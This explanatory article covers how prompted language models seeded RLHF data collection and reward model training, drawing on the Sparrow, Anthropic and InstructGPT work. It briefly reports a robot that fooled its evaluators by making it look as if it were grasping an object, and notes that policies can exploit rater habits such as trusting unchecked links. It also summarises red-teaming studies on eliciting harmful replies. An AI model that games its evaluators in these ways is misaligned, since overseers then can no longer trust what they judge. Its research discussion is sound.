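# Prompted language models as the starting point for human feedback and reward model training

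## What is the procedure, and where did it come from?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People compare the system's outputs and pick the ones they think are better, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the system then learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Developers use RLHF for goals that nobody can write as a formula, such as being helpful in conversation.

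People need responses to judge, so something has to write the first batch. DeepMind used an ordinary language model with a written prompt to do this for its dialogue system Sparrow (2022). For its helpful and harmless assistant, from the same year, Anthropic used a model trained to closely imitate a prompted one.

### The basic terms

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

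$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The model writes by drawing a token from these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Its first training, mostly on web text, teaches it to continue documents rather than answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that had no further training. Asked to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about Florida's governor, gambling law and the Gregorian calendar.

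A prompt is the text a model receives before it starts to write. If the prompt shows a polite and competent assistant at work, the most likely continuation is another good reply from that assistant, so the model tends to write one. A prompted baseline is a language model steered only by such a prompt, with no change to its parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Supervised fine-tuning changes those parameters by training the model further on chosen example responses until it imitates them.

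Other terms come from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives numerical rewards. A policy is the system's rule for choosing an action in each situation. Here the policy is the language model. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) treats the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. A reward model is a separate model that learns from human judgements to score responses. RLHF adjusts the policy so that its responses score higher.

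Developers also need to know how far training has moved the policy from its starting point. KL divergence measures this. For a conversation $x$ and possible responses $y$, with $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model it started from:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Suppose only two replies are possible and the starting model gives each a probability of 0.5. The policy's divergence from the starting model is zero if it keeps these probabilities and about 0.37 if it moves to 0.9 and 0.1. Training usually maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the starting model to increase the reward.

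### One round, step by step

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), the paper on Sparrow, gives the clearest description of a full round of human feedback and reward model training that starts from a prompted model. The starting model was Dialogue-Prompted Chinchilla, which is DeepMind's unmodified 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla with a hand-written prompt. The steps below are the ones used to train Sparrow, illustrated with invented conversations.

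A user asks why bread goes stale faster in the fridge. The prompted model writes four candidate responses. It writes two directly. For each of the other two it first composes a search query, the software sends the query to Google, and the model replies with a fragment of a web page in view. Say the first response blames dry air, the second explains that starch in the crumb hardens faster in the cold, the third gives the starch explanation with a supporting passage, and the fourth wanders off into how to freeze a loaf. A rater, someone whom DeepMind pays to judge the model, reads all four and picks the third. That choice is a preference comparison, and the conversation continues from the response that won. (Sparrow's raters also chose among candidate lines for the user's side, which the model wrote too.)

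Adversarial probing is a separate task in which a rater tries to make the model break one assigned rule, such as not claiming to have preferences or feelings. For example, the rater might chat about baking for a while and then ask which bread the model likes best. If the model replies that it has always loved rye, the same rater marks the rule as broken. The label records whether the model broke that rule in that conversation, and the rater doesn't choose between responses.

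DeepMind used the two kinds of judgement to train two reward models, both by fine-tuning Chinchilla. The preference reward model learns to score the third bread answer above the other three. The rule reward model takes a conversation and a rule, and estimates the probability that the dialogue model broke the rule.

The next step is to update the policy. The policy receives the opening of a conversation and writes one response, which the reward models score. The training algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens in high-scoring responses and lowers it for those in low-scoring ones. The openings come from a dataset of questions, earlier conversations with raters, hostile questions written by a second prompted model, and dialogues in which the policy has played both sides. A KL penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring reply. Before this stage, Glaese and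 colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning to the prompted model behind Sparrow, using responses that raters had preferred and conversations in which the model had followed the rules.

If the reward models have learned the right preferences, sourced explanations become common and claims to love rye become rare. The improved policy then replaces the old one in conversations with the raters. When someone asks about stale bread again, the new policy produces four new candidates, and the new judgements are added to the old ones in the training set.

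The reward models can also be used without training the policy. In reranking, the system generates several responses to the same question (eight in Sparrow's case) and returns the one with the highest combined score. Reranking works with any policy, including the prompted baseline.

### Two jobs for the prompted baseline

The prompted baseline supplies the first data and can supply a large share of the total. When Bai, Jones and colleagues began the Anthropic project described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), their only model was a 52-billion-parameter one trained with context distillation, which makes a model behave without a prompt as it would with one. It performed much like a prompted model, and it produced all the responses in their base dataset, which had 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 from probing.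 A second dataset, with 52,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 2,000 from probing, used reranking to choose among responses from the same model. Policies trained with RLHF contributed only to the third dataset, which had 22,000 comparisons for helpfulness and none from probing.

In total, a near-equivalent of a prompted model wrote the responses in about 140,000 of the 162,000 comparisons (86 per cent), including essentially all of the probing comparisons.

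Developers also compare the trained versions with the baseline. A preference rate means little unless the reader knows which model was on the other side of the comparison. Sparrow's raters compared each trained version with two prompted Chinchillas, one that always searched the web and one that never did. Glaese and colleagues chose a three-way comparison because they feared that raters given only two options would habitually favour replies with evidence (or without it) and stop reading carefully. The trained versions generally used the same prompt as the baseline, so the difference between them reflects what training added. Bai and colleagues also used their context-distilled model as a baseline for comparison.

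A prompted model is useful as a source of training data if its responses vary, and some bad ones help because the reward model has to learn to recognize them. The model used as a baseline should stay fixed and be prompted as well as possible, since a careless prompt would make every later trained version look better by comparison.

### From robot clips to dialogue

The loop first took its present shape on simulated robots and Atari games. Researchers had already trained agents on human ratings, a line of work Lambert traces to TAMER, a system in which people scored an agent's actions one after another. That is far too slow for an agent that needs thousands of hours of practice. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people compare pairs of clips one or two seconds long, trained a reward model on the answers, and used its predictions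 in place of human judgments the rest of the time. People judged less than 1 per cent of the agent's behaviour. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, in under an hour.

The first clips in those experiments came from an untrained policy that moved at random. This works for a robot, because one random movement can be slightly closer to a backflip than another. It would hardly work for language, because a rater would be choosing between two strings of gibberish. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a plain-language account of the same work, also describes an early case of a robot fooling its evaluators. The robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers had to add visual cues to help the evaluators judge depth.

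Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to a pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. The starting model now wrote the first samples, and people picked the best of four. The team also used it as the standard of comparison, regularly showing raters two of its samples beside two from the current policy. The prompted baseline was later used in both ways. On style tasks such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone, 5,000 comparisons were enough for people to prefer the trained model 86 per cent of the time. Summarising went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were using copied text as a quick sign of accuracy.

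A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, sent raters large batches of questions instead of a continuous stream, and retrained on everything collected so far before sending the next batch. They also trained and supervised the raters closely, and found that raters agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73 per cent). People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written originals 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times larger that had only had supervised fine-tuning. Glaese and colleagues cite this work as the pattern for their own repeated rounds, though Stiennon and colleagues say that they kept changing their procedures and never ran the steps as a strict cycle.

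Their starting policy had learned from a large collection of Reddit posts, each summarized by the person who wrote it. No ready-made collection like this exists for a general assistant, so someone must write the examples, or the developer must find a way to start without them.

Two papers from December 2021 showed that a prompt alone could turn a language model into a conversational partner. At DeepMind, Rae and colleagues (2021) did this with the language model Gopher in *Scaling Language Models*, and Sparrow's builders later followed their method. At Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used a prompt of 14 fictional conversations in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They also added a chat interface that offered two responses at each turn and let the person pick one, which they used to compare models and collect feedback. Neither group trained its assistant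 with RLHF in these papers.

In 2022, Anthropic and DeepMind each started from a prompted language model, collected human feedback on its responses, and used that feedback to train reward models. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues updated the model their raters were evaluating about once a week in the project's last phase. They collected data on helpfulness separately from data on attempts to elicit harmful responses. DeepMind's Sparrow used 23 short, separate rules in place of a general notion of harm, and showed web evidence beside factual answers.

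OpenAI's InstructGPT, also from 2022, took the other route and began with supervised fine-tuning on roughly 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. Lambert treats InstructGPT as the standard recipe of the period, and OpenAI adapted it for ChatGPT. He writes that by 2026, leading models go through many rounds of training, with RLHF as one of several components, and that their developers no longer publish full details. The 2022 papers still give outsiders a complete description of the procedure.

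### The policy decides what people get to judge

The procedure has changed since 2017, but the model being trained has always written most of the responses that people judge. Christiano and colleagues tested collecting all the judgements at the start, on behaviour from the early policy alone. On the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a reward model that captured only part of the goal. The agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless identical rallies.

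Ziegler and colleagues describe the cause as distribution shift. The reward model learns from the starting model's responses but then has to score responses from a policy that writes differently. Its scores for unfamiliar responses can be badly wrong, and training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well. The severity of the problem varies by task. When comparing summaries of Reddit posts, raters preferred the model trained with continued collection of human judgements 71 per cent of the time, but for the style tasks continued collection made no real difference.

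Developers have two defences, and each has a drawback. The KL penalty keeps the policy's responses close to the kind the reward model was trained on, which Stiennon and colleagues give as one of its purposes, but it also limits how far the policy can improve. A new round of judgements brings the reward model up to date with the current policy, but the earlier judgements shaped that policy. Suppose the first raters were a little too fond of long answers with quotations. The policy stops giving the one-sentence explanation of stale bread, and the next rater sees four long answers. She can pick the best one, but she cannot record that a short one would have been better.

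Collecting responses from several sources is a partial remedy. Stiennon and colleagues included summaries from the current policy, the initial policy and human authors in the same batches. Bai and colleagues often ran several trained models at the same time, partly because they hoped to get more varied data.

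## Why start from a prompted model, and how good is one?

Raters need passable replies to compare, and an unprompted language model seldom writes them. When Askell and colleagues had people compare models in conversation, they left out completely unprompted ones, which would rarely have kept to the dialogue format or stopped at the end of a turn. A rater could still choose between two such replies, but a reward model trained on that choice would learn very little about what makes an answer good.

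### Paying for demonstrations instead

OpenAI solved this problem for InstructGPT by paying people to write the first good answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI selected with a screening test. The contractors also had to write the first requests, because customers of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, seldom submitted instructions. Some of these requests were arbitrary tasks, some came with several worked examples, and others were based on uses people had named when joining the waiting list for access. The final set for supervised fine-tuning had about 13,000 requests from contractors and customers. The fine-tuned models then wrote most of the replies that the contractors ranked.

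Ouyang and colleagues also tested how far prompting alone could improve GPT-3. Two of them competed to write the best text to place before a request so that GPT-3 would follow instructions. Each spent an hour on it, and the winner was the text that gave GPT-3's responses the highest reward model score. Raters liked plain GPT-3 least, then prompted GPT-3, then the model trained on demonstrations, then the models that had also gone through RLHF. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85 per cent of the time and to prompted GPT-3 71 per cent of the time, so a couple of hours' work on the prompt had closed part of the gap. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the test probably favours InstructGPT slightly, because the requests came from people who were using earlier versions of it.

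On this evidence, demonstrations give a better first model than a prompt does. A prompt can still be enough, because the first model only has to produce replies good enough to judge, and a few hours of writing can achieve that. Developers can also change a prompt the same afternoon the model misbehaves, whereas fixing a flaw that runs through 13,000 demonstrations requires new writing and new training. Bai and colleagues used no demonstrations and did not count them among the essential steps.

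### Inside a dialogue prompt

The prompt for Sparrow's baseline, which Glaese and colleagues print in full, opens by introducing a conversation between a user and Sparrow, described as a highly knowledgeable AI assistant that is respectful, polite and inclusive and always tells the truth. Fifteen short exchanges follow, and each line begins with the speaker's name. In some, the user asks a simple factual question, such as the year of the French Revolution. In others, Sparrow is cautious. It recommends a doctor when the user mentions a tingling leg, and it declines to give an opinion when asked whether one US president is better than the last.

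To get a reply, the software joins the prompt, the conversation so far and the assistant's name, and the model continues from there. The software samples only from the most probable tokens that together make up 80 per cent of the probability, which excludes the oddest continuations. If the model follows the pattern of the conversation, it writes the next speaker's name after its reply, and the software cuts the text there.

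The same method lets the model search the web. A second prompt adds two more speakers, Search Query and Search Results. In one sample exchange, the user asks why the sky is blue. A short query appears under Search Query, a passage about the scattering of light follows under Search Results, and Sparrow answers from the passage. In another exchange, the user asks when Big Ben was moved from Paris, and Sparrow corrects the mistake after a search.

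The software writes the label "Search Query" to get a query from the model, pastes in up to 500 characters of a web page, and then writes the label "Sparrow" to get the answer. In one version of the baseline, the software also chooses whether to search by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the two labels and continuing with the more likely one.

This worked moderately well without any training. When the baseline searched at every turn, raters judged 61 per cent of its answers plausible and supported by the evidence. The version that chose when to search reached 70 per cent, but it gave evidence in only 70 per cent of the turns where raters thought evidence was needed.

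A third prompt has the model play the user. It consists of a description that stresses the user's curiosity and natural follow-up questions, with no sample exchanges.

Glaese and colleagues revised their prompt after watching how the model behaved during evaluation. Reading a model's replies and editing its prompt in response is the simplest form of human feedback. The baseline in their published comparisons therefore had a polished prompt.

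A prompt still only gets the model to imitate a character. Askell and colleagues worried that the model would just copy an honest-seeming manner from its training data, for instance while implying that it can book a flight. Sparrow's prompt contains small examples of the problem. It has Sparrow claim that it "was trained not to have opinions" on political issues, which was untrue of the baseline, an unmodified language model. It also has Sparrow say that it is proud of its creativity, although one of DeepMind's rules forbids Sparrow to claim feelings.

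### Moving the prompt into the model

A long prompt leaves a model less room for other text. The 14 conversations that Askell and colleagues used as a prompt came to 4,600 words, which left only about 1,500 of the 8,192 tokens their models could read at a time. The prompt also used computing time and memory whenever the model wrote a reply.

Fine-tuning the model on the prompt itself, the obvious remedy, has a different effect from prompting because it changes the model's predictions for texts in general, rather than supplying the earlier part of one text. In an example from Askell and colleagues, a model with the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt gives a very high probability to 64 as the next token. A model fine-tuned on the same list does not give 64 a high probability at the start of a new text, though it picks up the pattern once the counting is under way. The model can also easily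 overfit when fine-tuned on only fourteen conversations.

Context distillation avoids both problems. It trains a model that sees no prompt to give the same probabilities as the original model gives with one. If $C$ is the prompt, $X$ the text that follows, $p_0$ the original model and $p_\theta$ the model in training, the loss is:

$$L(\theta)=D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

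The passages come from a large collection of ordinary text. In practice, for a passage of $T$ tokens, the training adds up the divergence at each position:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(x_t\mid C,x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\,\|\,p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\big)$$

Suppose the original model, with the prompt, gives a probability of 0.8 to a token that begins a direct answer to a user's question and 0.2 to everything else. Without the prompt, it gives 0.1 and 0.9. The loss at this position starts at about 1.36 and falls to zero when the new model gives 0.8 and 0.2 without the prompt.

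Askell and colleagues ran their 52-billion-parameter model over many passages, with the prompt before each one. At each position, they stored the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens and grouped all other tokens into one category. They then trained models of every size to match these probabilities. Half the passages were general training text, and half were Stack Exchange questions and answers formatted as conversations with an assistant.

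Contractors preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53 per cent of the time, which Askell and colleagues call weak evidence that distillation made the model worse. But the distilled model doesn't need the prompt, so its whole context window is free for the conversation.

### Better on fixed tests

Askell and colleagues used several fixed tests to measure the effect of their prompt. For the main one, they wrote about 200 pairs of replies, about 50 each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a miscellaneous category. They scored the model on whether it favoured the better reply in each pair, not on replies it wrote itself, and judged this by how much the question raised each reply's probability. The prompt clearly improved the results, and larger models gained more. Harmlessness improved too, even though none of the prompt's 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing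 a harmful request.

A second test measured toxic language. The models continued 1,000 sentence openings, half of them toxic, and an automatic detector scored 25 continuations of each. Without the prompt, larger models were more toxic. With the prompt, toxicity fell, and on the toxic openings it fell more in larger models. The prompt may not account for all of this reduction, because the researchers also rewrote each opening, for the prompted models only, as a request to complete the sentence in a non-toxic way.

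The prompt did little harm to other abilities, at least in large models. On Python programming tasks, it made the smaller models worse, apparently by confusing them, but it improved the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. A developer who wants to start from a prompt therefore needs a fairly large model.

### Little better under attack

A prompt that improves replies to a fixed list of questions may still fail against a person who is trying to defeat it. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) tested this at Anthropic in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made 38,961 attempts to get a model to say something harmful. Each worker talked to a model chosen at random, without knowing which type it was. At every turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from that reply.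 At the end the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful).

Workers attacked four types of model, each in three sizes. The "plain" model had a prompt with one sample conversation, because without it the model would not have behaved as a dialogue partner. The prompted model had the 14 conversations in its prompt or had learned them by context distillation. The third type drew 16 replies from the prompted model and showed the worker the two that a preference reward model rated least harmful. The fourth was the prompted model further trained with RLHF. The table gives the number of attacks on each, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

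| Model type | 2.7 | 13 | 52 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (one sample conversation) | 1,151 | 2,587 | 1,414 | No clear change with size |
| Prompted (14 conversations) | 2,044 | 2,174 | 17,739 | Not significantly harder to break than plain |
| Reranked (best 2 of 16) | 1,445 | 1,263 | 1,273 | Hardest to break, often because it was evasive |
| RLHF | 2,498 | 2,292 | 3,081 | Less harmful replies as size increased |

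Ganguli and colleagues measured success by the attackers' own ratings and by the lowest score that the preference reward model gave any reply in the conversation. The second measure favours the reranked and RLHF models, because both had used the same kind of score to select or improve their replies. It does not favour the prompted model in this way, and on both measures the longer prompt made little or no difference. At 52 billion parameters, the plain model scored slightly better than the prompted one. The main results held when Ganguli and colleagues adjusted for the attackers' skill and the harmfulness of their aims.

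The ratings are noisy. When other people reviewed 1,000 of the conversations, their agreement with the attackers and with one another about what counted as a success was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. This noise could hide a small benefit from the prompt, but probably not a large one.

Both sets of results can be true. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the sentence openings in the toxicity test were less adversarial than a live attacker. Unlike a fixed question, an attacker can try another approach after a polite refusal. Each harmful reply the attacker picks also stays in the conversation as another example for the model to continue, and the prompt contained no refusals to counter these examples.

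The two studies also made different comparisons. On the fixed tests, Askell and colleagues compared their prompt with no prompt, while Ganguli and colleagues compared 14 sample conversations with one. Askell and colleagues had already found signs that the extra conversations make little difference. In ordinary conversations, contractors preferred the full prompt to a prompt with a single conversation 56 per cent of the time at 13 billion parameters and 53 per cent at 52 billion. Much of the benefit may come from the first example, which gets the model to act as an assistant.

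Ganguli and colleagues directed almost half of their attacks at the largest prompted model because they needed the results to train the preference reward model.

### Making the prompt worse on purpose

A good prompt can make failures too rare to train a reward model on. Glaese and colleagues found that their baseline often broke the rules on helpfulness and correctness, but produced harmful language only infrequently or when users provoked it. Because they had no stock of harmful examples to base their rules on, they took likely harms from the research literature and then looked for cases. The rule reward model needed such cases to learn from, and having raters elicit them takes time and money.

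One experiment used a second, weaker prompt to make the work easier. This prompt omitted the statement that Sparrow is respectful, polite and inclusive and tells the truth, and it had eight sample exchanges instead of fifteen. The missing exchanges included one about a doctor and a tingling leg, one in which Sparrow refused to compare presidents, one that avoided a gender stereotype and one in which Sparrow denied having emotions. The questions about the French Revolution and particle physics stayed, so the model could still hold a conversation but had fewer examples of restraint to follow.

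The experiment compared two ways of instructing people who probe the model, and it produced 1,078 dialogues. The software randomly chose the normal or the weaker prompt for each dialogue. Mixing the prompts was sensible because a model with the weaker prompt may fail in ways the real assistant would not, and a reward model trained only on those failures could learn to spot the wrong things.

### From prompted models to trained assistants

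Later language models responded much better to a prompt alone. *In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) tested the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 without fine-tuning. GPT-4 compared its answers to 300 test requests with those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. With no examples in the prompt, Llama 2 won 11.4 per cent of the comparisons. With about nine examples, which a search program picked for their similarity to the request, it won 78.4 per cent. With examples picked at random, it won 62.9 per cent. Meta's chat version of the same model, trained with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, won 84.1 per cent.

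The safety of these answers was less reliable. When asked for a brutal, abusive insult, the model refused in some attempts and complied in others. The example answers in Han's prompts also came from ChatGPT, so although the language model had no fine-tuning, it was imitating an assistant that had already learned from human feedback.

Anthropic had moved away from the prompted model by the end of 2022. The method in *Constitutional AI* (2022) starts from an assistant already trained by RLHF, using human feedback on helpfulness only, and then trains it to be harmless. The initial assistant answers requests competently but still fails often. Bai and colleagues had found that assistants trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful replies than those trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Starting from a helpful-only assistant serves the same purpose as Sparrow's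 weaker prompt, but with a more capable model.

A developer starting a project now will usually have a trained assistant available and can steer it with a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. Leading developers have published few details, so the older experiments are the main guide to how starting this way changes the data.

Starting from a strong assistant instead of a prompted language model probably makes the comparisons harder, so the first round needs more careful raters. Bai and colleagues found that their preference reward models became less accurate when both replies in a pair had high scores. They give three reasons: telling two sophisticated replies apart may take more ability, the training data contain few such pairs, and the two scores are close together. People have the same difficulty. When Askell and colleagues tested prompted models, contractors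 preferred the 52-billion-parameter model to the 13-billion-parameter one only 55 per cent of the time. Askell and colleagues attributed this to the contractors' training and incentives rather than to similarity between the models.

The first round of feedback is also no longer strictly the first, because earlier raters have already shaped the assistant's replies. Measuring the combined effect of all the human feedback still requires a comparison with the original language model, given a good prompt.

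## How do raters choose among candidate responses?

A reward model can learn only what raters can express in the rating task. Anthropic and DeepMind gave their raters quite different tasks in 2022, so they collected different kinds of information.

### Two replies or four

Anthropic's raters were crowdworkers who held their own conversations with the model. A crowdworker typed a request, read two replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and wrote the next message in response to it. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. The two replies came from either the same model or different ones. Bai and colleagues mostly let the crowdworkers decide what counted as helpful, hoping that many varied opinions would be as useful as a smaller set of carefully checked ones.

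Crowdworkers also marked how strongly they preferred the winning reply. Bai and colleagues threw out every comparison with the weakest mark and weighted the rest equally. This removes many choices that were nearly random. It also means that the reward model is never trained on ties, and that a moderate preference counts as much as an overwhelming one.

Sparrow's raters wrote nothing in the comparison task, because the model generated the user's lines as well as Sparrow's. Raters' choices among the user's lines trained the reward model to recognise good questions, which Glaese and colleagues needed when they later trained Sparrow on conversations where it generated both sides. The drawback is that raters judge answers to questions they never asked, whereas someone who asks for help with her own cover letter knows which version she would send.

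Sparrow learned when to search the web from four-way comparisons, in which raters chose among two replies based on a search and two without. Each choice gives information about the wording of the reply, the quality of the search, and whether the reply needed a search at all. A passage from a web page helps when the user wants the radius of the Earth, but it looks odd when the user has only asked "How are you?", so the rater will pick a reply without one. Having two replies of each kind is useful because, with only one of each, it would be unclear whether a rater who picked the reply without evidence objected to searching in general or just to that passage.

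Sparrow learned when to give evidence only from raters' choices among replies, yet its best version matched their view of whether a reply needed evidence about 90 per cent of the time. In 7 per cent of cases the raters wanted evidence and Sparrow gave none, but in about half of those cases they changed their minds after reading its reply.

A choice among four replies also yields more data per decision than a choice between two. The winner beats each of the others, so picking the best of $n$ replies gives $n-1$ pairwise results, which is three for four replies instead of one for two. The order of the losers remains unknown. A full ranking would give $n(n-1)/2$ results, or six for four replies, but takes the rater longer.

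However, a comparison still has a winner when all four replies are poor. Sparrow's raters could flag such comparisons, and Glaese and colleagues used the flag to keep the scores of those replies low.

| | Anthropic's assistant | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the user's side | The rater | A model, with the rater choosing among its lines |
| Replies per turn | Two | Several; four in the data on searching, two with web evidence and two without |
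| What the rater records | The better reply and the strength of the preference | The best reply, whether all are poor, and answers to questions about evidence |
| Preparation | Light guidance; researchers spot-checked workers' writing | A tutorial and comprehension checks |

### Judging facts with the evidence in view

Sparrow's raters answered several questions before they chose the best reply. They first said, before seeing any replies, whether the AI should search the internet to support its response. Then, for each reply with evidence, they said whether it was plausible, meaning reasonable, on topic and possibly true, and whether the evidence convinced them that it was correct. For each reply without evidence, they said whether it was plausible and whether quotations from the internet could support it.

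These answers separate failures that a simple preference would combine. For the question about stale bread, suppose the page includes a passage about starch hardening in the cold. A reply that attributes staling to dry air is plausible but unsupported. A reply that accurately repeats a different passage, about how to freeze a loaf, is supported but does not answer the question. Either could lose the comparison, and the reward model would have to infer the reason. Answering the questions for every reply probably also makes raters read all four.

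Showing raters a passage as evidence for a reply makes their job easier. A rater who doesn't know why bread goes stale would otherwise have to look it up, and she has little reason to do that when working through dozens of comparisons. With the passage in view, she only has to check whether it supports the reply.

At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only replies that were both helpful and honest. The researchers did not expect much fact-checking, and they report that crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work, though they give no figure. One click is enough to catch a dead link, but a link makes a reply look well sourced even if nobody follows it. Sparrow's software, by contrast, fetched the source passage itself and showed it to raters, so the model could misread a source but could not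 invent one.

A supported reply can still be false. Glaese and colleagues did not examine how trustworthy the sources were, and a rater who sees one short passage cannot tell whether other pages contradict it. The software did not block forums, and Sparrow often found convincing search results to back up medical advice or even stereotypes. Some of the researchers had to fact-check 200 conversations to estimate how often replies were true.

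Other ways of helping people judge AI output also had mixed results. Glaese and colleagues cite one experiment in which critiques written by a model helped people notice flaws in summaries, and another in which explanations did not make people more accurate.

### How often raters agree

Bai and colleagues chose the same response as their crowdworkers in about 63 per cent of about 320 comparisons. They call this agreement poor; choosing at random would produce 50 per cent agreement.

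A simple model helps to interpret this figure. Suppose each comparison has one right answer, and two people each find it with probability $p$, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement}=p^2+(1-p)^2$$

Agreement of 63 per cent then corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.75, so each person would be wrong on about a quarter of the comparisons. The 77 per cent agreement that Stiennon and colleagues found on summaries corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.87. The tasks were different, and Bai and colleagues suspect that their sample was harder than usual, because their reward model was also several points less accurate on it.

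Part of the gap probably comes from how the two groups managed their raters. Stiennon and colleagues trained theirs closely. Bai and colleagues picked out about 20 crowdworkers who had produced some 80 per cent of the early data, and kept those who wrote sophisticated and varied dialogues, on the theory that people who write well also judge well. They did not select raters for agreement. Relying on so few people also makes it less likely that individual errors will cancel out.

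Some disagreement remains even among careful people, because conversations are hard to judge. Glaese and colleagues reproduce their own discussion of a chat in which a user asks Sparrow for help finding a boyfriend, ideally someone kind "like you". Sparrow replies that it cannot feel love and is clearly not male. One researcher objected that Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. A colleague pointed out that it had assumed only that the user wanted a boyfriend, and the first researcher agreed. Someone else then noticed that "clearly not a male" leaves open whether Sparrow has some other gender, a flaw both had missed.

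Random disagreement does less damage than one might expect from the 63 per cent figure, because a reward model learns the general tendency across thousands of choices. Anthropic's largest reward model was trained to predict the crowdworkers' choices, yet it agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. But averaging does not remove a habit that raters share, such as trusting links, and the policy can learn to exploit it.

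Raters also may not know everything the developer wants. Many of the people who compared Sparrow's replies had never worked on the tasks about its rules. Glaese and colleagues suspect that some of them unknowingly chose replies that broke a rule.

### Why the candidates must differ

No comparison can reveal a preference that none of the options expresses. Suppose a rater likes one-sentence answers, but the model writes one only 5 per cent of the time. If a share $p$ of the model's replies has some feature, and the software draws $n$ replies independently, the chance that the rater sees some replies with the feature and some without it is:

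$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

If each reply independently has probability $p=0.05$ of being short, the chance that a rater sees both a short answer and a longer one is 9.5 per cent with two replies and 18.5 per cent with four. So in more than four-fifths of four-way comparisons, the rater cannot show a preference for short answers. If the model never writes short answers, hiring more raters will not reveal that preference.

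*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), by researchers mostly at Meta, tested how far this problem affects people's values. It began with a survey of 15,000 people, 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample in each country. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as how to overcome stage fright, and chose among four replies to each. One was the default reply from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The researchers selected the other three to cover a scale of values, with one at each end and a balanced one between them.

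Most of the requests used one of two scales from earlier research on values around the world. One runs from traditional values (religion, family, authority) to secular-rational values (reason, individual choice). The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (tolerance, the environment, a say in decisions). People's choices varied widely within every country.

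Zhang and colleagues then gave the same requests to 21 leading models and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to place the replies on the two scales. In English, almost all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41 per cent of people's scores fell within the region the models covered. Models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly. In Hindi, some gave more traditional and survival-oriented replies.

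The other 59 per cent of people did not necessarily dislike the models' usual replies, because the main analysis leaves out every case in which someone chose the default Llama reply. People chose that reply 61 per cent of the time in the United States, 35 per cent in India, and between those figures elsewhere, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random choice. Zhang and colleagues excluded these cases because the default reply usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, which gave that side of the scale an extra option. When they put the cases back, the scores shifted towards self-expression, but a sizeable group in every country still leaned towards survival values. The survey is good evidence that people's choices vary when the options do, but weaker evidence that most people are badly served.

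Developers usually sample candidate responses independently from a model, with some randomness in the choice of each token. Zhang and colleagues found that, averaged across the models, a set of four such replies included at least one traditional reply only 15 per cent of the time and at least one survival reply 30 per cent of the time. More randomness did not reliably make these replies more common, because it can change the wording of a reply without changing the values it expresses.

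They instead asked one model to write all four replies together and instructed it to make the replies represent diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of reply in the set makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60 per cent and the share with a survival reply rose to 53 per cent, although the instruction mentioned neither.

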